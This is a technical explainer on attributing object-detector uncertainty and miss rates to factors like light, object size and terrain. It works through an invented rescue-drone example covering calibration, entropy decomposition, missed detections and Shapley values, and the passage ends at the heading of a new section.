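# Attributing model uncertainty to input factors such as lighting, object size and terrain in vision systems

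## What it means to attribute uncertainty to a factor

Object detectors are computer vision models that find objects of a given kind in an image and draw a box around each one. They work better in some conditions than in others, and the engineers who build, buy or approve them want to know which conditions, such as fading light, small or distant objects, or broken ground, make them perform worse. Uncertainty attribution is an attempt to answer this numerically by dividing a model's uncertainty, or the difference in uncertainty between two situations, among regions of the image or among input factors. Input factors are conditions of the scene, the object or the camera that can be named and can vary between images. Their recorded values for each image are called metadata.

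Take an invented case. A rescue service has a drone whose camera feeds a detector that looks for missing people. To test it, the service places volunteers on a hillside, flies over them and counts how many the detector fails to find. It sorts the results by two factors, the light and the size of the person in pixels. These are the invented miss rates:

| | Large object | Small object |
|---|---|---|
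| Day | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Dusk | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each entry belongs to one condition cell, a single combination of factor values. The service also records the terrain (grass, rock or forest), which is not in this table.

The detector plainly misses small people at dusk most often, but the table alone doesn't determine how much of this is due to dusk and how much to small size. Going from day to dusk adds 6 misses per 100 large people and 24 per 100 small ones, so "the effect of dusk" is not a single number until someone picks a rule for dividing the joint effect. A more basic difficulty is that the detector's output does not include miss rates. The service could calculate the ones in the table only because it knew where the volunteers were.

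### The reported score and the failure rate

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), a talk on work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes the usual design of an object detector. A backbone network processes the image, then one branch outputs the four coordinates of a box and another outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.9 for car, 0.001 for street light and 0.05 for person. The box takes the class with the highest probability. These probabilities already express a kind of uncertainty, but most standard detectors give no margin of error for the coordinates. Heim's team used a special training technique to get a mean and a spread for each coordinate.

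In the general set-up of *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a detector predicts many boxes, each with a confidence score, and a threshold on the score discards most of them. One common score is the probability that the box contains any object, multiplied by the probability of the class. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), that product often over- or understates the true uncertainty. In the drone example, the detector may have predicted a box for a volunteer but given it a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 removes that box, and the service counts a miss. The table holds for one fixed threshold and would change with a different one.

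Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in a single output, computed from the model's own output distribution. Failure probability is the chance that the output is wrong under given conditions, regardless of the predictive uncertainty. The miss rates in the table are estimates of failure probability.

In a search for missing people, the most serious errors are missed detections, and these have no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. At dusk, the invented detector misses 40 of every 100 people who appear small in the image, so an average over its accepted detections covers only the other 60. Detectors also give no probability that a region, such as an empty hillside, is unoccupied, a gap that *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) addresses. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes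 a partial fix, which is to correct the class probabilities against known answers, subtract each from one, and multiply the results to get a probability of background. This helps only where the detector has proposed a box, because elsewhere there are no class probabilities to multiply.

Averaging over whole frames doesn't solve this problem. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) compared reported uncertainty in drone detection across difficult conditions, over about 12,000 frames. The averages came mostly from background, and the differences between conditions were negligible, so the comparison could not show which conditions were hard.

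One option is to calibrate the scores first. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 70 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs and then shown a bird. The classifier will very likely favor one class. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly but "dog" even worse, most of the probability goes to "cat".

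Recalibration helps, but it addresses a narrower question than the rescue service's. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. The improvement can also be limited to some inputs. In the empty-space experiments, one method cut the calibration error of two detectors from 0.9915 to 0.0023 for test boxes of one fixed size, but on boxes of other sizes the error returned to roughly its original level. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work on street scenes with added fog, where recalibration improved the scores but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately.

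Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether an uncertainty threshold still works when conditions change. They used laser-ranging (LiDAR) data rather than camera images, and studied false detections rather than misses. They chose a threshold that kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones under a limit in one condition, then used it unchanged in another. When they counted frame by frame, detectors exceeded limits fixed in advance after moves to far distance and to rain. In rain, uncertainty still separated wrong detections from right ones at least as well as before by the standard measure, even though the threshold no longer kept the share of wrong detections under the limit. This evidence is only suggestive, because neighbouring frames of one recording are not independent, and when Patel and Jung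 counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to establish whether the threshold worked or failed.

An analyst can attribute either the reported uncertainty or the failure probability, and must say which. If both rise at dusk, the drone can warn its operator. If only the failure probability rises, attributing the reported uncertainty will not reveal the problem with dusk. Heim's early results were encouraging because uncertainty rose when objects overlapped or hid one another and also when the detector made errors, but he called the quantitative part preliminary.

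### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the drone's detector reports high uncertainty for small people at dusk. Whether more dusk images would help depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suitable training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from what the model has not learned. More data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the image.

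Model (epistemic) and data (aleatoric) uncertainty are parts of the total uncertainty, and one factor can contribute to both. Gawlikowski and colleagues partly separate the factors by listing illumination and object size among the real-world variations behind model uncertainty, and image resolution and sensor noise among the sources of data uncertainty. Dusk, however, contributes to both kinds. Less light makes the image noisier, and more training can't remove that noise. Dusk images may also be rare in the training set, a gap that a few weeks of flying at dusk would fill. Similarly, a person who appears small in the image covers fewer pixels, and the training set may contain fewer such examples.

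*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the inputs it receives. If the drone also has a thermal camera, for example, training may be able to reduce uncertainty that no number of colour images could have removed.

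The standard way to compute the split uses an ensemble, several networks that engineers train separately for the same task, and a quantity called entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no output with probability p of "person", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For an ensemble of M members with outputs p₁ to p_M and average output p̄, the decomposition is

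H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average of the ensemble members' entropies and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information, I, is the total entropy minus the expected entropy and represents epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same output and grows as they disagree more.

If one member of a two-network ensemble outputs 0.9 for "person" and the other outputs 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits are mutual information, because each network is fairly confident but their predictions conflict. If both members output 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is expected entropy and none is mutual information. The average output alone cannot distinguish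 the two cases, though the first suggests that more training data might help and the second suggests that it might not.

| Member outputs | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The last row shows that mutual information can be close to zero even when two members disagree about which answer is likelier. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism: mutual information stays low when members give diffuse but distinct outputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds, from earlier studies, that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fall to near-random performance once there is a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty.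 Noisy dusk images are probably such a case. High mutual information is a reason to try more data, but it doesn't show that the data will work.

Each detector in an ensemble outputs its own set of boxes, so comparing the detectors requires grouping the boxes that seem to show the same object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) assigns a confidence of 0 to any member with no box in a group, and Patel and Jung do the same in one of their two measures. A miss by some members therefore counts as disagreement. If every member misses the person, though, there is no group and no entropy to divide.

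### Three questions under one word

Suppose a single frame from the drone shows a small figure beside a boulder at dusk, and the model gives a low score. Someone who asks what the uncertainty is due to could mean at least three things.

They may want to know which region of the image is responsible for the uncertainty. A heat map over the pixels can show this, for example by marking the shadowed edge of the boulder. The map applies only to this one frame, and it can't really single out dusk as the cause, because dusk affects the whole image.

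They may instead be asking which recorded condition goes with high uncertainty. The answer comes from the metadata of many frames and is an association, as in the miss-rate table, which is a simple version. If the pilots flew their dusk sorties mostly over rock, some of the difference between day and dusk would be due to the rock, a problem known as confounding.

In the most demanding sense, attributing uncertainty to a factor means showing that the uncertainty would fall if that factor alone changed, such as the light on the same person on the same slope. If the two factors fully caused the differences in the table, waiting for daylight would cut the miss rate for a small person at dusk from 0.40 to 0.16. Flying lower, so that the person fills more pixels, would cut it to 0.10. Changing altitude would therefore help more, even though people may notice the poor light first. But sorting old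 flights into cells cannot show that the two factors caused the differences. That takes an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. Gillis and Trappenberg describe explaining uncertainty by input features, including methods that look for a change in the input that would lower it, as a largely open direction.

### Which answer a decision needs

Two terms from safety engineering connect these questions to decisions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. A triggering condition is one that exposes a weakness in the system and can lead to hazardous behaviour.

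The second term comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers only road vehicles, so applying the term to a drone goes beyond the standard's scope. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Dusk would be a candidate triggering condition for the drone if it leads the detector to miss someone and the search team then crosses that slope off its map.

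A data request tells a flight crew what to photograph, so it has to name recorded conditions, such as small people, dusk and rock. A heat map can add detail, such as boulders with hard shadows, but nobody can schedule a flight from one. In aviation, the operational design domain (ODD) already partly serves this purpose. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as the frame for selecting and collecting data as well as for stating operating conditions. The request also needs some sign that the uncertainty is epistemic, which is why *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) calls separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty crucial for decision-making. Strictly, whoever requests the data is predicting the effect of changing the training set rather than the scene, and only retraining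 can test that prediction.

An operating limit is harder to support. If it only grounds the drone in some condition cells, the measured miss rates in the remaining cells are enough, provided that future flights resemble the recorded ones. A rule such as "at dusk, fly lower" also assumes that lower flight will reduce the misses, so supporting it requires evidence about what happens when someone changes the altitude. Both kinds of limit should be based on failure probability, because a limit based on reported uncertainty would overlook any failures that the uncertainty scores don't reflect.

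Recorded conditions are good enough for a test plan, even if they are somewhat confounded. Engineers use the attribution only to choose which conditions to test first, then measure the miss rate in new tests, so a wrong attribution wastes flights but does not put a false miss rate into the safety case. The plan can't skip a condition because the detector passed in another. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target under one condition counts as evidence for a triggering condition only after a test under that triggering condition, and that engineers should report how many independent recordings the test used.

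## Choosing the factors and the uncertainty measure

An attribution can only divide uncertainty among recorded factors. If a rescue service keeps no record of wind, it cannot attribute misses to wind shaking the camera. It may blame them on rocky terrain instead, because exposed ridges are both windy and rocky. The initial list of candidate factors should therefore be longer than the list used in the final analysis.

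*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven influences on a perception system's uncertainty about the true state of the world. Two vary from image to image. One is the situation, which the paper suggests measuring by distance, illumination, clutter and occlusion (how much of the object something else hides). The other is the sensor, with its resolution, noise, calibration and placement. Four arise during development: an unclear definition of the object, situations missing from the data, disagreement among image labelers, and uncertainty about what the model has learned. The last is a mismatch between development and operation, such as a camera mounted at a different angle.

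The influences from development can be mistaken for input factors. Suppose the service adds old footage to its test, and people label it by eye. They agree about a person standing on grass by day, but not about a shape at dusk that may be someone under a tarpaulin. Some of the misses recorded at dusk will then come from disputed labels. Czarnecki and Salay propose measuring this problem with statistics on labelling disagreement, which the service could calculate for each condition cell.

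### From sources to factors

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to find candidate factors. Its "State Tree" sorts possible sources of trouble into three branches: Self (the perceiving system and its camera), Environment (surroundings such as sun, mist and trees) and Target (the objects the system looks for). A "Factor Tree" then links sources to factors, and factors to the task. In one example, sunlight shining into the camera produces glare, which saturates the image, and the detector has trouble finding other vehicles.

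In the drone example, dusk leads to misses along several such paths. With less light, the camera keeps its shutter open longer, and the drone's movement blurs the small image of a person across neighbouring pixels. The camera also amplifies the weaker signal, which adds noise. Dark clothing, a property of the target, stands out less against a dark slope.

Drawing the tree helps an analyst decide what to record. The sun's elevation is easy to record and supports a rule about when to fly. Motion blur takes more work to record, but doing so might show that flying more slowly at dusk would avoid many misses. An analyst who includes both factors should expect the misses to be attributed partly to each, because blur is one way dusk causes misses.

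The framework's last component, a Perceptual Factor Model, predicts the result of the task, such as the probability of detecting a car, from the values of sources or factors. Williams reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the trees reveal factors that other teams overlook or that the model predicts well.

Published lists are a useful check on a team's own factor tree. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for NRTK, a toolkit that simulates degraded images, gives the impact, root cause and affected domains of 20 risks. Some are easy to forget, such as video compression errors, text burned into the image, and cameras that switch to monochrome in low light. If the drone's camera switched to monochrome, the miss rate might jump at one light level instead of rising gradually. However, a drone team that filtered the list by domain would miss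 vibration, poor focus, sensor noise and mist, which the list assigns only to ground and sea systems even though drones plainly encounter them too.

Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, divide the operational design domain into seven levels by scale. From largest to smallest, these are the wider domain, the scene, groups of similar objects, the single object, the side of the object that faces the camera, the object's parts, and the patterns on its surface. They object that an older scheme, the six-layer model of urban traffic, sorts objects by function and movement but leaves out how an object relates to its surroundings.

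In one scenario that Padusinski and colleagues analysed, a test of whether a vehicle recognised a person crossing the road failed repeatedly because the detector mistook a speed-limit marking on the road for a car and the vehicle stopped. A tester who had recorded only the pedestrian's speed and distance would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. They analysed only three scenarios, by hand, so these examples illustrate the taxonomy but do not test whether it is complete.

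### Size and terrain

"Object size" can mean a length in metres, a distance or a number of pixels. For a simple camera, the three are related by

h = f × H / Z

where h is the object's length in the image in pixels, H is its real length across the line of sight, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. Take an invented camera with f = 2,000, looking straight down from 100 metres. A person lying down, 1.7 metres long, covers 34 pixels. A child 1 metre long covers the same 34 pixels from about 59 metres.

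These two cases have the same pixel size, but on a misty day there is more mist between the camera and the adult. Of the possible remedies, flying lower reduces the distance and increases the pixel size, while a longer lens only increases the pixel size. The service should log distance as well as pixel size, because an analysis of pixel size alone cannot separate the effects of these remedies.

Detectors often shrink an image before processing it. If the camera's frames are 4,000 pixels wide and the network's input is 768, the 34-pixel person shrinks to 6 or 7 pixels. The analyst should therefore use the person's size at the network's input. This size should come from the person's true outline, because a person the detector missed has no predicted box to measure.

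Confusing these meanings can produce a wrong explanation. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on street images from clear days and tested them, without retraining, on another dataset's images of fog, rain, snow and night. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it draws false boxes. At night it fell by 22 to 34 per cent for cars and by 77 to 88 per cent for buses. Mahin and colleagues attribute the stability of cars partly to their size and distinctiveness, but buses are larger. Another possible explanation is that the training images contained about 140,000 cars and only 2,700 buses. The bus figures are also rough, because the night images contained only 57 buses.

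The service's three terrain categories (grass, rock and forest) describe the type of surface. Texture is a separate factor, because rock can be a smooth slab or a field of boulders the size of a crouching person. Forest also hides people from above, so the service should record occlusion separately.

Slope affects the image partly through distance. If the drone flies level at 100 metres above its launch point and the hillside rises 40 metres, the person lying down is 60 metres away and covers 57 pixels. An analyst who used the height above the launch point would conclude that steep ground makes people easier to find.

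For texture, it makes sense to measure the area around the person, because an average over the whole frame would mostly describe the hillside. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) grouped infrared drone images by signal-to-clutter ratio, a measure of how strongly the person stands out from the local background.

### Recording the values

| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
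| Annotation by people | Terrain, occlusion, posture | Slow, and people disagree about hard images |
| Flight and camera logs | Altitude, speed, shutter time, sun elevation | A wrong clock or position affects every value |
| Image statistics | Brightness, contrast, texture | Depend on camera settings as well as the scene |
| Simulator records | Any factor, exactly | Describe a simulated scene |
| Vision-language models | Terrain and weather in large archives | Errors may vary with the conditions under study |

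Ronan, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection*, combined image statistics with a log. They drove a small robot car along a two-metre track towards a stop sign and varied the room light, the background and the speed. From each image they calculated the brightness (the average grey level), the contrast (how far the colour values spread around their averages) and the total length of edges. The speed came from the wheels. The detector's confidence also changed with distance, so they compared each score with one from the best conditions at the same distance:

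loss of confidence = baseline score − observed score

A model trained on the four values predicted this loss with a typical error of 0.045, compared with 0.054 for always guessing the average loss, so the values carry some information about it. Ronan and colleagues call the accuracy modest. They also removed the distance intervals with unusual losses, which they thought glare had probably caused. Removing these intervals may have made the data cleaner, but it also excluded a factor that a real robot would encounter.

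Image statistics can also be unreliable measures of outdoor lighting. A camera with automatic exposure can make a dusk scene almost as bright as a day scene, though noisier and more blurred. Average brightness would then fail to separate dusk from day, but the sun's elevation, calculated from the time and position, would still do so.

Padusinski and colleagues argue that people cannot hand-label factors at several scales across terabytes of recordings, so testing needs automatic labelling. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words, can sort thousands of frames into grass, rock and forest. But some conditions may be hard to recognise from the image alone. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, for example, camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog. Before relying on automatic labels, the service should check a sample of them from every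 condition cell against labels from people who don't know whether the detector found the person.

The cost of label errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. For small people, the invented miss rate is 0.16 by day and 0.40 at dusk, a difference of 0.24. Suppose that 20 per cent of the frames labelled "day" are really dusk and 20 per cent of those labelled "dusk" are really day. The measured miss rates become

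day: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.208

dusk: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.352

The measured difference shrinks to 0.144. In general, if a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, the measured difference is (1 − a − b) times the true one. A badly recorded factor therefore looks less important than it is, and the analysis can attribute part of its effect to a well-recorded factor that varies with it.

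This formula assumes that the label errors are independent of the misses. If an annotator tends to write "dusk" whenever the person is hard to make out, the errors exaggerate the effect of dusk instead of understating it.

Coarse bins cause a different distortion. Suppose the "small" bin contains very small people, with a miss rate of 0.22 by day, and moderately small people, with a rate of 0.10. An even mix gives the 0.16 in the table. If 80 per cent of the people in the "small" bin on the dusk flights were very small, the miss rate would rise to 0.196 even if the light had no effect, and in a table with a single "small" column the increase would look like an effect of dusk. The service should store the exact pixel size and sun elevation and create the bins later, so that it can check whether moving the boundaries changes the results.

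### What to attribute

After recording the factors, the analyst chooses which measure of uncertainty to divide among them. One candidate is softmax entropy, the entropy of the probabilities that the softmax function produces from a classifier's raw outputs. Computing it takes a single pass through the network. For the drone's yes-or-no output, the entropy is H(p).

Entropy can be misleading when a detector starts to miss an object. Suppose the score for a real person drops from 0.5 in fading light to 0.02 in near darkness. The entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.14 bits, so the detector appears more certain in the darker image. Scores of 0.2 and 0.8 also have the same entropy, 0.72 bits, although a threshold of 0.5 discards the first box and keeps the second. Using the score itself avoids both problems.

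Mutual information from an ensemble is a good measure for questions about training data, but it requires several trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one. It runs the network repeatedly on the same image and switches off a different random part each time.

Results with ensembles and dropout have been mixed. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that both were poorly calibrated and reduced accuracy in 3D object detectors. Changing the ensemble size or the method of merging boxes did not help. Poorly calibrated uncertainty values could still rank conditions correctly, but a team should test this on its own data before relying on it.

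For the position of a box, the usual measure is the variance of its coordinates, or its square root, the standard deviation. Some networks predict a spread directly. Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, instead ran a network with dropout 10 or 100 times per image, grouped the boxes that seemed to show the same object, and calculated for each edge

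σ = √( Σ (bⱼ − b̄)² / (N − 1) )

where bⱼ is the edge's position in run j, b̄ is the average position and N is the number of boxes in the group. If five runs put the left edge at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 pixels, σ is about 1.6 pixels. That is 4 per cent of the width of a 40-pixel box but 20 per cent of an 8-pixel one. Heidecker and colleagues divide by the box size for this reason. An analyst has to choose one version and report it, because the choice can change how much size seems to matter.

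Coordinate variance does not measure whether the box contains a person, and it is only a rough guide to how accurately the box is placed. Most of the box measures that Heidecker and colleagues tested correlated weakly with how well the box fitted the object, though the average overlap between the repeated boxes did better. Ordinary accuracy scores will not reveal a bad variance estimate. In one experiment in *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), a perfectly placed box kept a perfect average precision no matter how uncertain its reported position was.

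Failure probability measures what the rescue service cares about most, but it requires the true positions of the people and a rule for when a person counts as found. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) gives the usual rule, which is that the predicted and true boxes must have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

This rule can create a size effect of its own when objects are very small. Zhang and Su calculate the IoU for a predicted box that is the right size but shifted 2 pixels horizontally and 1 pixel vertically. For a 32 by 96 pixel box, the IoU is about 0.87, a clear success. For a 4 by 12 pixel box, it is 0.30, which counts as a failure.

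They suggest a measure based on distance instead. For boxes of equal size, it equals exp(−d/C), where d is the distance between the centres and C is a constant for the dataset (15.6 pixels for theirs). It gives 0.87 for both boxes. Among detections that failed the IoU rule and had no other person to match, 83.8 per cent passed the distance measure with a cutoff of 0.5, and 99.2 per cent passed with a cutoff of 0.3.

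A box that is two pixels off still sends a search team to the right place, so the rescue service could count a person as found if the centre of the box falls within, say, five metres of them on the ground. If it used the IoU rule, some of the misses it attributed to small size would be people the drone had in effect found.

Failure probability also depends on the score threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night when it used a threshold chosen on clear-day data to limit misses to 20 per cent. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought misses back within that limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. If the threshold varies between conditions, part of the effect of darkness therefore appears as false alarms. Using one threshold for all conditions makes the miss rates comparable.

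For the drone, failure probability at a fixed threshold is the best main target. The service can also analyse the score to learn whether the detector would warn the operator, or mutual information to learn whether more training images might help.

### People without a box

Analyzing only the accepted boxes leaves out the missed people and underestimates the effect of any factor that causes misses. Suppose five volunteers receive scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 by day, and dusk lowers each score by 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts all five by day, with an average score of 0.70. At dusk it accepts only three, with scores of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. Their average is 0.65, so dusk appears to lower the average score by 0.05, a third of the real drop.

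The results of Mahin and colleagues fit this pattern. For one of their detectors, YOLOv8m, 74 per cent of "person" boxes were correct on clear days and 78 per cent at night, but the share of people it missed rose from 46 to 68 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the boxes would have concluded that the detector coped well with darkness.

Running a detector many times with dropout finds some of the objects that a single run misses. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Heidecker and colleagues' standard network missed 14,565 of 36,335 labelled objects. With dropout and 100 runs per image, the number fell to 5,926, but those objects still had no prediction from which to calculate an uncertainty. The share of predictions that matched no object also rose, from 37.5 to 58.5 per cent.

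The service can reduce the problem by storing the detector's boxes before the threshold removes them. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2023) shows a street scene in which boxes with scores below 0.3 included both real objects and false detections, and the score could not separate them. With volunteers in known positions, the service can tell which of its low-scoring boxes show real people. It can then split the misses into people whose box scored too low and people who never had a box. A lower threshold could recover only the first group.

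An analyst could enter a score of 0 for people with no box. That is reasonable for the score but not for entropy, because H(0) is 0, so a complete miss would count as complete certainty. It is safer to start from the list of volunteers and use "found" or "missed" as the outcome for each one.

Some models do assign a probability to places without a box. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) added a component for objects that the detector finds poorly, such as distant or partly hidden ones. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* builds a whole detector on the same mathematics, a Poisson point process. The network estimates how densely objects occur at each point of the image. Adding up that density over a region gives an expected number of objects, Λ, and the probability that the region is empty is

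P(empty) = exp(−Λ)

If Λ is 0.1 for a patch of hillside, the probability that nobody is there is about 0.90. An analyst could compare this probability across lighting conditions and terrain types, even where the detector drew no boxes. The model alone captures only aleatoric uncertainty, so it could still assign a confident but wrong value to a patch unlike anything in the training images.

All of this assumes that the list of people is complete. The list is complete when the service places the volunteers itself, but annotators of old footage may overlook the same small figures at dusk that the detector overlooks, and those misses are not counted. *Integrating Deep Learning and Spatial Statistics in Marine Ecosystem Monitoring* (2025) found that ignoring objects missing from the reference labels considerably biased its estimates of object density. The missing objects were most strongly associated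 with crowding. A statistical correction reduced the bias, but it relied on assumptions about where the labels were likely to be incomplete.

### Calibration within each cell

If the analysis uses scores at all, they should mean the same thing in every condition. A check on the whole test set cannot establish this. Suppose the drone's detector produces 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.7:

| | Boxes | Correct | Share correct |
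|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 600 | 0.75 |
| Dusk | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |

The invented detector is perfectly calibrated at this score overall, but it is slightly underconfident by day and overconfident by 0.20 at dusk. Every box has the same score, so an attribution based on scores would find no difference between day and dusk, even though a box at dusk is twice as likely to be wrong. The overall calibration also depends on the mix of flights. If half of the boxes came from dusk, only 62.5 per cent would be correct.

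Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, define the local error as

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

where Y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, f(X) is the score, and E is the average over inputs of kind x. A negative value means overconfidence. In the example, δ is +0.05 by day and −0.20 at dusk, and the weighted average is zero. Their method searches for groups of inputs with similar errors without needing labels for the groups, which could help if the overconfidence follows a condition that nobody recorded. They tested it on artificial data and language models, so its value for images is unproven.

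The most common summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts boxes into bins by score, measures the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin. Mahin and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each condition. For their three YOLO detectors, it stayed between 0.012 and 0.022 in every condition, even though average precision at night was less than half its clear-day value. For DETR, another detector, it rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. DETR's average precision was only 0.28 even on clear days, so its result may reflect poor training more than its design.

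YOLO's low ECE values do not show that its scores are safe to use at night. ECE ignores missed objects, and it gives more weight to bins with more boxes, so a large number of low-scoring boxes that are indeed wrong can keep it small. For the drone, it is more useful to check only the boxes near or above the threshold, separately for each cell.

That check needs enough boxes in each cell. If the true share correct is 0.50, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.035 with 200 independent boxes and 0.11 with 20. The overconfidence of 0.20 at dusk would stand out with 200 boxes but could be chance with 20. Boxes from the same pass over the same volunteer are not independent, so the actual standard error is larger. If a cell has too few boxes, the service can merge it with a neighbouring cell or fly more missions in those conditions. Until then, it should not compare that cell's scores with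 the others.

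## Attributing uncertainty from recorded conditions with Shapley values

In the invented drone table, the detector misses 4 per cent of large people by day and 40 per cent of small people at dusk. To divide the difference of 0.36 between light and size, the rescue service can change one factor at a time and note how much the miss rate rises at each step. The answer depends on which factor changes first:

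| | Due to light | Due to size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light changes first | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Size changes first | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Dusk accounts for less when the light changes first, because the person is still large at that step. The table gives no reason to prefer either order, so the usual solution is to average over both. The averages, 0.15 for light and 0.21 for size, are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players.

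### The formula and its conventions

For n factors, the Shapley value of factor j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The value function v(S) is the quantity to be divided, here the miss rate, when the factors in S take their values from the image in question (dusk, small) and the rest stay at the baseline (day, large). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With two factors, each set has a weight of 1/2. If the service added terrain as a third factor, the weights for light would be 1/3 when it comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, 1/6 when only size comes before it, and 1/6 when only terrain does.

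Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, list four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The values add up to the whole difference. Two factors that make the same contribution to every set get the same value, and a factor that never contributes gets zero. If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

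Despite these properties, 0.15 does not measure the effect of dusk. Changing only the light adds 0.06 to the baseline and changing only the size adds 0.12. The remaining 0.18 of the rise is the interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The formula gives half of it, 0.09, to each factor. This equal split is a convention, and it can mislead someone who uses the values to decide what to change. If the light causes the difference, waiting for daylight would cut the miss rate for a small person at dusk by 0.24, not 0.15.

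The strength of the interaction also depends on the scale. In this table, dusk multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 for large and small people alike, and small size multiplies it by 4 in either light. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, so both orders attribute 40 per cent of the rise to light and 60 per cent to size. On the original scale, light's Shapley value is 42 per cent of the rise. The two results are close here, but in general an analyst has to state which scale an attribution uses.

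The attributions also depend on the baseline. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most common software for this, normally compares an image with the average over a dataset instead of with one chosen condition. If the four cells contain equal numbers of people, the average miss rate is 0.175, and the rate for a small person at dusk is 0.225 higher. Dusk alone brings the expected rate to 0.25, the average of the two dusk cells, and small size alone brings it to 0.28. Averaging each factor's contribution over both orders gives about 0.10 for light and 0.13 for size. If most of the flights had taken place at dusk, the average would include more dusk images, and dusk would get a smaller value. A fixed baseline, such as a large person in daylight, makes results from different test campaigns easier to compare.

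### A surrogate model for many factors

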